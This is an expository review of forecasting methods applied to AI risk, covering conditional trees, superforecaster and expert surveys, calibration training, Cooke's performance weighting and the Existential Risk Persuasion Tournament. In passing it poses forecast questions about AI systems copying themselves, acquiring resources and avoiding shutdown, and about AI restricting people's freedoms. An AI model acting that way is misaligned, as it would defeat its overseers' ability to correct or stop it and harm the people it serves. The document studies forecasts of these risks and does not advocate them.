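The Forecasting Research Institute has used conditional forecasts to find out which future events would be most informative about AI risk. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes hour-long interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events, usually for 2030, 2050 and 2070, that they considered at least 10% likely and that would change this probability a lot. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with the probability of extinction updated at each branch.

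The team turned the interviewees' suggestions into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The organisers used these answers, along with ratings from colleagues standing in for the experts, to choose a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question.

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their forecast. It depends on both the size of the change and the chance of its happening. To measure the size of a change from probability p to probability q, they used

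D(q, p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is zero if the forecast stays the same and grows as it moves away. The value of information is the average of this quantity over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(c) · D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) · D(P(U | not c), P(U)).

One superforecaster's answers show how this works. The event was that by 2030, AI systems would be stopping large numbers of people from doing things like voting, moving freely or using their money. The superforecaster gave this a 0.5% chance, and said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. For the weighted average to stay at 0.1%, the probability without the event has to be about 0.05%. The first change has a size of 0.367 and the second 0.00015, so

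VOI = 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 ≈ 0.0020.

Learning whether extinction will happen would give this person the most value possible, 0.0079 on the same scale. The question's value is therefore about 25% of that maximum.

The other seven superforecasters valued this question far less. The average across all eight was 3.55% of the maximum, the highest for any question about 2030. Without this one person, the average would have been about 0.5%.

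The team also had the superforecasters rate ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times more informative. The comparison favours the interview questions, because the organisers had chosen most of them for their promising scores in the first round, and the popular questions for the number of people who had answered them. Still, it shows that popular questions, such as whether AI will pass a certain version of the Turing test, can provide very little information about what forecasters ultimately want to know.

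This exercise can't show whether the forecasts were accurate. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well people make conditional forecasts, and their participants often struggled to make coherent ones. For example, someone might give extinction a 1% chance overall, an event a 20% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if the event happens. The last two forecasts imply at least a 2% chance of extinction, which contradicts the first. The survey software detected such contradictions and prompted participants to revise their answers.

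The superforecasters had answered most of the questions two months earlier in the one-minute round, which gives some evidence of how stable the results are. For questions about 2030, the values of information from the two rounds were almost uncorrelated (0.03). For later dates the correlation was 0.99, but that depended heavily on a couple of high-scoring questions, and for the rest it was between 0.1 and 0.4. The rounds differed in the time allowed and sometimes in the wording, so this isn't a clean test of stability. Still, anyone planning to monitor the top-ranked events should probably get more people to rank them first.

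The trees were more useful for showing where people disagreed. Eleven experts who were worried about AI also rated the questions, with four to six answering each. They found it especially informative to ask whether, in 2070, there would still be no broadly capable AI system that researchers were confident was aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals people intend. The question's informativeness was 15% of the maximum for the experts but only 0.4% for the superforecasters. Assuming that no such system existed made the experts more worried on average and the superforecasters less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters pictured a world in which nobody had built such capable AI. If so, the question couldn't isolate the disagreement, because the two groups were imagining different worlds.

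### If AI speeds up AI research

In August 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress and ten superforecasters gave the probability that AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, a tripling of the pace.

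The measure of progress was "effective compute". If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and better methods double what each unit of computing power achieves, effective compute has grown fourfold.

The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The organisers then asked both groups to assume that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Under that assumption, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5.

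Nearly all of the change in the forecasts came from the superforecasters. Taken at face value, the experts' forecasts imply that one of the most impressive things AI could do for research would barely change the chance of faster progress. But some experts may already have expected it to happen. Medians can also hide individual changes in opposite directions, and with only eight people, one or two different answers could shift them.

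Not all conditions had this effect. Both groups thought it would mean little if AI beat humans at a set of day-long research tasks, since many of them already expected this by 2027. The experts thought threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving in one year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The experts' medians were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained.

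Part of this gap may come from the two groups reading the condition differently. The experts' written reasons show that most of them took threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. A follow-up could state in the condition whether AGI had arrived.

The pilot gives tentative evidence that the two groups disagree less about whether capable AI would speed up research than about what faster progress would do to the world. It didn't test accuracy or stability.

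### If AI progress is rapid, what happens to the economy?

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, reached a similar conclusion about economics. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The organisers told participants that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it. Participants gave each scenario a probability, then forecast economic growth and other outcomes overall and under each scenario.

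On average, economists gave slow AI progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The middle half of economists gave slow progress a chance of between 17% and 60%. If their economic disagreements came mainly from different expectations about AI, asking everyone to assume the same scenario should have brought their economic forecasts closer together.

By contrast, the gap between economists and AI experts grew when their forecasts assumed rapid progress. For the late 2040s, the median economist forecast yearly growth of 2.5% overall, and the median AI expert forecast 3.0%. Under rapid progress, the medians were 3.5% and 5.3%, which widened the gap from 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points.

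Individual economists also disagreed, and Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition to divide this disagreement into differing views about AI progress and differing views about economics. Invented figures illustrate the two sources. Two economists both expect growth of 2.4% without rapid progress and 3.5% with it, but one gives rapid progress a 7% chance and the other 20%. Their overall forecasts differ by only 0.14 percentage points. Another two both give rapid progress a 14% chance and differ only in the growth they expect it to bring, which is 2.5% for one and 6% for the other. Their overall forecasts differ by 0.49 points, all because of their views about economics.

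In the real data, disagreement about the effects of capable AI mattered more than disagreement about how soon it would arrive. This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and differ about AI. Many of the economists wrote that technologies such as electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, which supports the finding. But Karger and colleagues assume that people read the scenarios in broadly the same way. If some economists imagined a more capable AI than others did, the analysis would wrongly count that difference as disagreement about economics.

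They also caution that the difference between the rapid and slow forecasts isn't purely the effect of faster AI progress. A world with rapid progress might also differ in other ways, such as more investment or fewer wars.

This study didn't test accuracy either, since its forecasts are for 2030 and 2050. Even in those years, a panel will have to decide which scenario came closest, and nobody will be able to score the forecasts that depended on the other two. The study offers only indirect evidence on stability. The organisers looked for contradictions, such as overall forecasts that didn't fit the conditional ones, and invited people to correct them. The corrections changed the groups' forecasts only slightly, but this doesn't show what people would have said if asked again from scratch.

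### When a condition comes true

A conditional forecast can also serve as a prediction of the forecaster's future opinion. If someone says that an event would double their estimate of a risk, and the event happens and nothing else changes, they should double their estimate.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, came fairly close to testing this. They surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus, some with help from AI chatbots and some without. The forecasters predicted the trial's result, estimated the probability that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, and said how different trial results would change that probability.

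The chatbots were much less helpful than most forecasters had expected. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Most people who changed their minds moved in the expected direction, but they had also seen each other's forecasts by then, so the trial's result may not have been the only cause. A stricter test would collect each person's new estimate before showing them anyone else's answers, then compare it with the estimate they had given in advance for that result. McCaslin and colleagues propose a similar check on the conditional trees once the first questions resolve in 2030.

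## Calibration training and weighting experts by test questions

Feedback rounds and decomposition help people with one question at a time. An organiser can also train forecasters beforehand, or find out which of them forecast well and give their answers more weight. The evidence for training comes mostly from volunteers who forecast world politics, while the evidence for weighting comes from scientists and engineers who estimated quantities in their own fields.

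### An hour of training

The Good Judgment Project, which produced the superforecasters, tested training over four years. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how the project randomly assigned volunteers to a short course or a control group. Each year, the volunteers could choose among 100 to 150 questions about politics and economics.

The course took less than an hour. In the first year it had two versions. One taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, use statistical models where possible, and watch for common biases. The other taught them to imagine best and worst cases and question their assumptions. The project merged the two in the second year and added a module on political reasoning in the third.

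Chang and colleagues use Iraq to illustrate the advice about similar events. Before the 2003 invasion, US intelligence agencies thought it highly probable that Iraq had programmes for weapons of mass destruction. About 13% of all countries had such weapons, as did about 17% of countries in the Middle East. Someone who started from 17% would have needed a lot of evidence to become nearly certain.

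The average Brier scores below count every possible outcome of a question, so they can range from 0 (perfect) to 2.

| | Control group | Trained group | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, probability course | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| Year 1, scenario course | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| Year 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| Year 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| Year 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Every difference was statistically significant. Trained forecasters were ahead at both the start and the end of each tournament year, which lasted about nine months. It is unclear how much longer the effect of a single course would last, because returning volunteers stayed in the same group and the course kept changing.

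One weakness of the comparison is that Chang and colleagues left out anyone who forecast on 30 or fewer questions in a year. If the course discouraged some of the less committed volunteers, the comparison would overstate the benefit of training.

Part of the benefit of training may have come from extra effort. Trained forecasters made more forecasts per question in every year, and this seems to explain some of their advantage in the first and third years. A one-shot survey would lose that part of the benefit, since respondents can't update their answers.

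In the fourth year, trained forecasters also ticked boxes to show which of the course's principles they had used. Comparison with similar events was the only principle significantly associated with better scores. This is just a correlation, and people presumably cite similar events when a question has obvious ones.

### Confidence and accuracy

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, studied three years of the same tournament. They measured each forecaster's confidence as the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome they considered most likely, then checked how often that outcome occurred.

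Among people working alone, those without training were 64.9% confident on average and right 60.7% of the time, while those with training were 63.5% confident and right 61.5% of the time. Training cut overconfidence from about 4 percentage points to 2, mostly because people gave lower probabilities and partly because they picked the right outcome more often. In teams, overconfidence fell from 2.8 points to 0.7, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

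The effect didn't fade during the year. Without training, people in their third year were no better calibrated than newcomers.

Extreme forecasts were the least reliable. Forecasters claimed complete certainty in 7.8% of their forecasts, and these came true only 84% of the time. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time.

Even the untrained group was less overconfident than people in laboratory studies, who are overconfident by about 9 points on average. Moore and colleagues suspect that prompt, regular feedback was important, but they can't confirm it because everyone in the tournament got feedback. They also admit that if feedback was important, calibration should have improved with experience.

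Both studies measured individuals, so they don't show how much training improves a group's average. The benefit may well be smaller for a group, because averaging already moderates extreme forecasts. The project got its best combined forecast by moving the average back towards 0% or 100%. Neither study tested whether training makes answers more stable.

### From test questions to weights

Roger Cooke's classical model changes how much each expert counts rather than trying to improve the experts. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) gives the formulas.

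Suppose two AI researchers, Ana and Ben, each give 5%, 50% and 95% values for ten test questions. One question is how many thousand papers a conference will receive next year. Ana answers 10, 25 and 50, while Ben answers 50, 55 and 60. The true figure turns out to be 30.

An expert's three values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Call these shares p₁ to p₄, and call the shares actually observed s₁ to s₄. With N test questions, the mismatch is

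2N · Σ sᵢ · ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where an empty interval adds nothing. Over the ten questions, Ana has 1, 4, 5 and 0 true values in the four intervals, giving a mismatch of 1.50. Ben has 3, 2, 3 and 2, giving 10.62. The probability of so large a mismatch arising by chance, which is the calibration score, is 0.68 for Ana and 0.014 for Ben. (The calculation uses a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is only approximate for ten questions.)

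To score information, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains both experts' values and the truth, then extends it by a chosen percentage at each end. For the question about papers, this range is 10 to 60, and adding 10% of its width at each end makes it 5 to 65. If rᵢ is the share of the range that an expert's interval i covers, the information score is

Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/rᵢ).

The score is zero for someone who spreads their probability evenly over the whole range, and rises as they concentrate it. Ana scores 0.19 on this question and Ben 1.36. The analyst averages the score over all the test questions, but for simplicity the table uses these scores as the averages.

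| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 0.19 | 1.36 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.019 |
| Share of the weight | 87% | 13% |

Ben's answers are seven times as informative, but Ana's calibration score is almost 50 times as high, so Ana gets most of the weight. The calibration score nearly always dominates the weighting because it can differ between experts by several orders of magnitude.

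Suppose Ana now gives high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years and Ben gives it 80%. The equally weighted average is 55%, and the performance-weighted average is 36%. The analyst also tries different cut-offs for the calibration score and keeps the one whose average scores best on the test questions. A cut-off of 0.05 would exclude Ben, leaving Ana's 30% as the result.

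### Testing the weights on new questions

Because the analyst chooses the weights to do well on the test questions, a good score on those questions doesn't show that the weights help on others. The target questions seldom resolve in time to check, so researchers set aside some of the test questions, calculate weights from the rest, and score the weighted average on the ones they set aside.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies with panels of 4 to 21 experts. For every possible split of each study's test questions, they used 80% to set the performance weights and the other 20% to score both methods. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies. If neither method were better, a result this lopsided would occur about 0.1% of the time.

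*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the analysis to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42 of them. Weighting experts may be worthwhile because about three quarters of the 530 experts in these studies were so badly calibrated that a standard 5% test would reject their probabilities.

Performance weights did better because they gave narrower ranges, not because they were better calibrated. On the held-out questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. In the original 33 studies, performance weights roughly doubled the information score, which corresponds to ranges about half as wide. Performance weights clearly win when the two scores are multiplied, but a cautious decision-maker might prefer the wider, slightly better-calibrated ranges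 from equal weights.

Performance weights also brought the central estimate slightly closer to the truth. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of getting a single number: averaging the experts' best guesses, taking the median of an equally weighted average of their whole distributions, and taking the median of a performance-weighted average of those distributions. Typical errors were 32% smaller with the second method than with the first, and 39% smaller with the third. (Cooke and colleagues report the ratios of the errors, 1.46 and 1.65, as improvements of 46% and 65%.) Most of the gain therefore came from asking for a whole distribution, and performance weights cut the remaining error by only about 12%. Even that may be an overestimate, because the errors were measured on the same questions used to set the weights.

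In one of their examples, 48 experts on food-borne disease estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of the experts' best guesses was 533, while the medians of both averaged distributions were close to the true figure of 200. A few very high guesses can ruin an average. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that expert errors seem to have very fat tails, meaning that huge misses are fairly common. Adding more experts may therefore not stabilize the average of their guesses.

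### The case for equal weights

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights work on new questions and whether they give experts a reason to be honest on every question. To test the first, he removed one test question at a time from 14 studies. Performance weights did better in nine, which would happen by chance about 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng repeated this with more studies and found a significant advantage in 2008 but none in 2009.

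Cooke (2008) called performance on new questions the most important issue that Clemen had raised. Cooke later argued that testing this by removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads five times in ten. The experts deserve equal weight, and their average forecast is a 50% chance of heads. If an analyst removes one of the tails, the other nine tosses favour the expert who said 80%, who gets four times the other's weight. The weighted average then gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the weighted average does badly whichever toss is removed.

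This is a good objection to Clemen's test, but it also shows how much the weights can depend on a single question. Real studies have the same problem. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Only eight experts received weight from any set, and seven of them got anywhere from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out. They conclude that such tests support the method in general, not the weights in any one study.

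Clemen also had good reason to ask about honesty. An expert whose ranges contain all ten true values, with five on each side of the middle estimate, gets a calibration score of 0.55. The same expert could raise the score to 0.68 by deliberately giving an absurdly high range for one question, because a calibrated expert should miss about one in ten. Cooke designed the score to reward honesty in the long run, but ten questions are too few to guarantee that it will.

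Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *There is Data, and then there is Data*, argue that only experiments can show whether weighting experts unequally is useful. They doubt that anyone can measure expertise reliably enough to base weights on it. A reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), objects that their evaluation ignored a large body of public data on how experts had performed.

Cooke and colleagues have since used that data to test whether experts differ in skill or only in luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of real experts' answers, and repeated this 1,000 times per panel. If only luck separated the experts, a real panel's average calibration score should beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

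This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better at test questions than others. Cooke and colleagues also treat it as evidence against equal weights, but that doesn't quite follow, because ten questions may measure real differences in skill too poorly to be useful. Partly for this reason, economists have often found that simple averages do as well as weights estimated from past errors.

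The balance of evidence still favours performance weights on questions similar to the test questions. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the analyses of 33 and 49 studies, but the data are public, and other researchers have reached the same conclusion. Colson and Cooke describe an earlier analysis by Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, in which performance weights did better in 45 of 62 studies. Researchers still need a set of studies that fix the weights in advance and whose real target questions have resolved. These studies wouldn't need separate groups, since an analyst can calculate the performance-weighted and equal-weighted averages from the same answers.

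### What this offers for questions about AI

None of the 33 applications that Cooke lists is about AI; they cover subjects such as volcanoes, invasive carp and airport safety. Choosing superforecasters for AI panels is a crude way of weighting people by their past performance, because it gives everyone else in the original tournament a weight of zero, as Colson and Cooke point out. But superforecasters earned their scores mostly on questions about geopolitics.

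Most AI researchers have never had their forecasts scored, and mass surveys select them for their publications. Cooke reports in the magazine Resources that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status. If AI resembles the fields Cooke has studied, selecting researchers for their publications is a poor way to find good forecasters.

AI Impacts' fixed-probabilities questions already collect answers in almost the format the classical model requires, but good test questions would be harder to find. They should resemble the target question and resolve within months or a few years. Examples include next year's best score on a benchmark and the computing power used to train the largest model. Someone who predicts these well may understand the pace of AI research but could still be wrong about whether it leads to machines that can do every job, and no test can check that before decision-makers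 need an answer.

The answers to test questions about AI are also likely to be correlated. If progress next year is faster than expected, most benchmark scores will be high, and everyone who expected fast progress will look well calibrated. The calibration score is calculated as if the questions were independent, but ten correlated questions might contain little more information than two or three. An organiser could reduce this problem by spreading the questions over several years and including some on hiring, costs or regulation.

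If a survey the size of AI Impacts' included ten test questions, some overconfident respondents would also look like excellent forecasters by luck. Suppose 1,700 respondents all give 90% ranges so narrow that they contain the true value only half the time. About 18 of them would still capture at least nine of the ten true values. Cooke and colleagues advise against measuring uncertainty by sending questionnaires to large numbers of experts and recommend interviews or supervised meetings instead.

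Heavy weighting could also make the group's answer less stable. If one person out of 20 gets all the weight, the panel's forecast for HLMI is that person's forecast, and a slightly different set of test questions might have chosen someone else. Organisers should therefore publish the equally weighted forecast as well, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the test.

Training is easier to add, and AI researchers may need it more than the tournament's volunteers did. Moore and colleagues cite Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, who were overconfident by more than 20 percentage points on long-range questions in their own fields. People forecasting short-range events outside their fields were overconfident by only about 3 points. AI researchers estimating the date of HLMI are also answering a long-range question in their own field, whereas the tournament's questions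 stayed open for 114 days on average.

The advice to start from similar events is hard to apply to HLMI. One forecaster might look at how long earlier technologies took to replace particular jobs, another at how often researchers have met their own deadlines, and they could reach very different dates. Training might still make answers more stable. AI Impacts could easily test this by giving a random half of its next sample a short course and checking whether the gap between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers is smaller in that half.

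## What months of structured argument about AI risk changed

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, combined private estimates, feedback, discussion and written reasons. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports 169 participants, made up of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Other accounts give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, which may be correct, since a reader discussing the same summary puts the number of superforecasters at 88.

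Participants moved through four stages, from private forecasts to discussion between teams, and each team wrote up its members' main arguments. If this kind of structure narrows disagreement, it had the most room to do so on AI, where experts and superforecasters were furthest apart.

The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as world population falling below 5,000) by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. Four months of argument had hardly moved either group. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite the money offered for persuading others.

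Argument barely shifted the forecasts, but they look less consistent across related questions. The superforecasters gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or something equally transformative. The definitions differ, so the answers don't strictly contradict each other, but the gap resembles the one between HLMI and FAOL in the mass surveys.

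The superforecasters also gave a 3.75% chance that by 2070 world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in a single year. They had separately forecast the price of computing power and the spending on it, which are inputs to a well-known model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Running the model with those forecasts gives a probability of about 35%. Someone who distrusts the model can consistently accept both the direct forecast and the input forecasts, but the ninefold difference matters to anyone quoting the superforecasters on AI timelines.

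### Paying people to predict each other

Since nobody can score forecasts for 2100 yet, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what other forecasters will say. For questions about years after 2030, XPT participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts.

Suppose a superforecaster thinks extinction from AI has a 0.5% chance but expects the experts' median to be 4%. When asked to predict that median, the superforecaster should answer 4%, and the 0.5% estimate gets no direct credit. Reciprocal scores therefore measure skill at predicting other people's estimates. They are evidence about the risk itself only if people with that skill also tend to have good judgment about the distant future.

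The XPT asked people to predict the forecasts of two groups that held different views, which also rewards knowing those groups. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes a version that avoids some of this problem. Forecasters with excellent records would be divided at random into two teams, and each team would predict the other's median. Because the teams are alike, the best way to predict that median should be to study the question and work out the most defensible answer.

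Even the purer version has a problem, which Karger and colleagues discuss at length. If everyone expects the other team to say 5%, everyone does best by saying 5%, whatever the evidence suggests, and the same is true of 0.01%. Both answers are equilibria, meaning that nobody can gain by being the only one to change their answer. They want ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical, leaving honest effort as the only equilibrium. But no such rule can remove a mistake that all the forecasters honestly share, since each team would correctly predict the other's mistake and be rewarded for it. Karger and colleagues recommend treating these scores warily, as an imperfect substitute for real accuracy.

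In the XPT, participants with better reciprocal scores gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. The best-scoring fifth of the experts had a median of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole. This pattern may suggest that the lower numbers are more trustworthy, but it doesn't prove that they are.

I would be cautious about that inference, for two reasons that the tournament's own results supply.

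Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another, so their advantage may reflect familiarity more than insight. People also tend to assume that others think as they do. If participants assumed that superforecasters agreed with them, those who put the risk at 0.4% would have been almost exactly right, and those who put it at 20% would have scored badly. This tendency alone could produce a correlation between good reciprocal scores and low estimates of risk.

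### Who took part and who stayed

The XPT took months, compared with 16 minutes for a questionnaire, and many participants dropped out. A reader commenting on the tournament's announcement cites dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. The reader suggests that spending so long on a forecasting contest was a stranger choice for an expert than for a superforecaster, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

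Dropout can also move a group's median when nobody has changed their mind. Among participants who answered the survey after the tournament, the median tournament forecast for extinction from AI was 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for experts, compared with 0.38% and 3% for all participants in those groups. Only the set of people differed, so a fair measure of persuasion has to compare the first and last forecasts of the same individuals.

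The experts were an unusual group from the start. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI risk is common in that movement. ESPAI, the mass survey, also has a selection problem, but AI Impacts invited every author it could reach and did not mention risk in the invitation.

It is hard to say what the tournament added to the mass survey's numbers. ESPAI respondents gave a median of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years, while the XPT's AI experts gave 3% for extinction alone by 2100. These figures are close after allowing for the narrower outcome, but that doesn't show that months of work had no effect on the experts' estimates. The different group, different question and heavy dropout could easily hide an effect in either direction. The reading material may also have pulled the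 answers together. One reader found that it listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%.

### A smaller group and a search for decisive questions

After the tournament, some readers suspected that the participants hadn't engaged with each other enough. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together under agreed rules to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results.

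The organisers recruited 11 sceptics who had given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the XPT, nine of them superforecasters. They also recruited 11 people whom they expected to put the risk above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for questions that might change their minds. Moderators ran most of the calls and stepped in on the online forum when discussions turned combative.

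The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

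Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited policy responses to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were starting to take notice. Only one cited what sounds like a point from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them, which is why their median rose while their mean fell.

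There was no comparison group that spent the same two months reading the news, so we can't tell how much of even this mild convergence came from the project. By the participants' own accounts, the project probably accounted for less than half of it.

The organisers wanted decisive questions, or cruxes, that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would shift people's estimates for 2100. The search produced about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of the most promising into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and selected four for about an hour's work each.

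One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median pair of opponents on this measure had forecasts 22.7 percentage points apart, and they could expect the answer to narrow that gap by about 5%, to 21.48 points.

Arithmetic helps explain why better questions are hard to find. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 40% if some event happens by 2030 and 15% if it doesn't, while a sceptic puts it at 5.5% and 0.5%. The gap between them will be 34.5 points if the event happens and 14.5 if it doesn't. If both give the event a 40% chance, their forecasts today are 25% and 2.5%, a gap of 22.5 points. The gap they should expect after learning the answer is

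0.4 × 34.5 + 0.6 × 14.5 = 22.5.

On average, the answer brings them no closer. Now suppose the sceptic gives the event only a 10% chance, which lowers the sceptic's overall forecast to 1% and makes today's gap 24 points. If the real chance is halfway between their estimates, at 25%, the expected gap becomes

0.25 × 34.5 + 0.75 × 14.5 = 19.5.

This question narrows the disagreement by 4.5 points. Two people can jointly expect an answer to narrow their disagreement only if they disagree about what the answer will be. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI, so they could expect questions about 2030 to narrow their disagreement only a little.

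Low forecasts also limit how much change a forecaster can expect. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the full 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues point this out, and add that they may have missed the best questions. They also didn't ask what people would think if several surprising events happened together, which might change minds much more than any single event.

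### Why the two sides stayed apart

In their paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when a result is unlikely to prove them embarrassingly wrong. On this account, forecasters are more careful about next year than about 2100. The strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

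Both findings are consistent with the explanation, but also with others. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it far exceeds human abilities will make ordinary forecasts for the near future and alarming ones for later. People who mostly talk to like-minded colleagues often overestimate how many others agree with them. In the 2023 project, the concerned participants who changed their forecasts all lowered them, several in response to reassuring news about policy. That would be unexpected if they were looking only for confirmation.

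A direct test would ask people questions on the same subject that resolve at different times, and measure how much discussion changes their answers to each. If the delay before feedback is what matters, people should change their answers more on the questions that resolve soon.

Another possibility is that the two sides started from different priors, the probabilities they assigned before considering the specific evidence. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann: rational people with the same priors must agree on a probability once each knows the other's estimate and knows that the other is rational. XPT participants could see each other's forecasts and still disagreed, so at least one of the theorem's other assumptions must have failed. The assumption of identical priors is the least plausible of them.

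People with different priors can still disagree even when they interpret all the evidence the same way. A forecast of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, and 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999. Suppose two people with these forecasts see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Their odds become 10 to 3 and 10 to 999, or about 77% and 1%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 25 points to 76. To raise the sceptic's forecast from 0.1% to 25%, the evidence would have to be 333 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

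What participants wrote supports this explanation. The sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes. The concerned group started from what has happened to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics also gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. In the XPT, people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risks, which suggests that a general outlook influenced their answers. The pattern might also reflect how people use the percentage scale, given how far the public's answers fell when the institute asked for odds of "1 in X".

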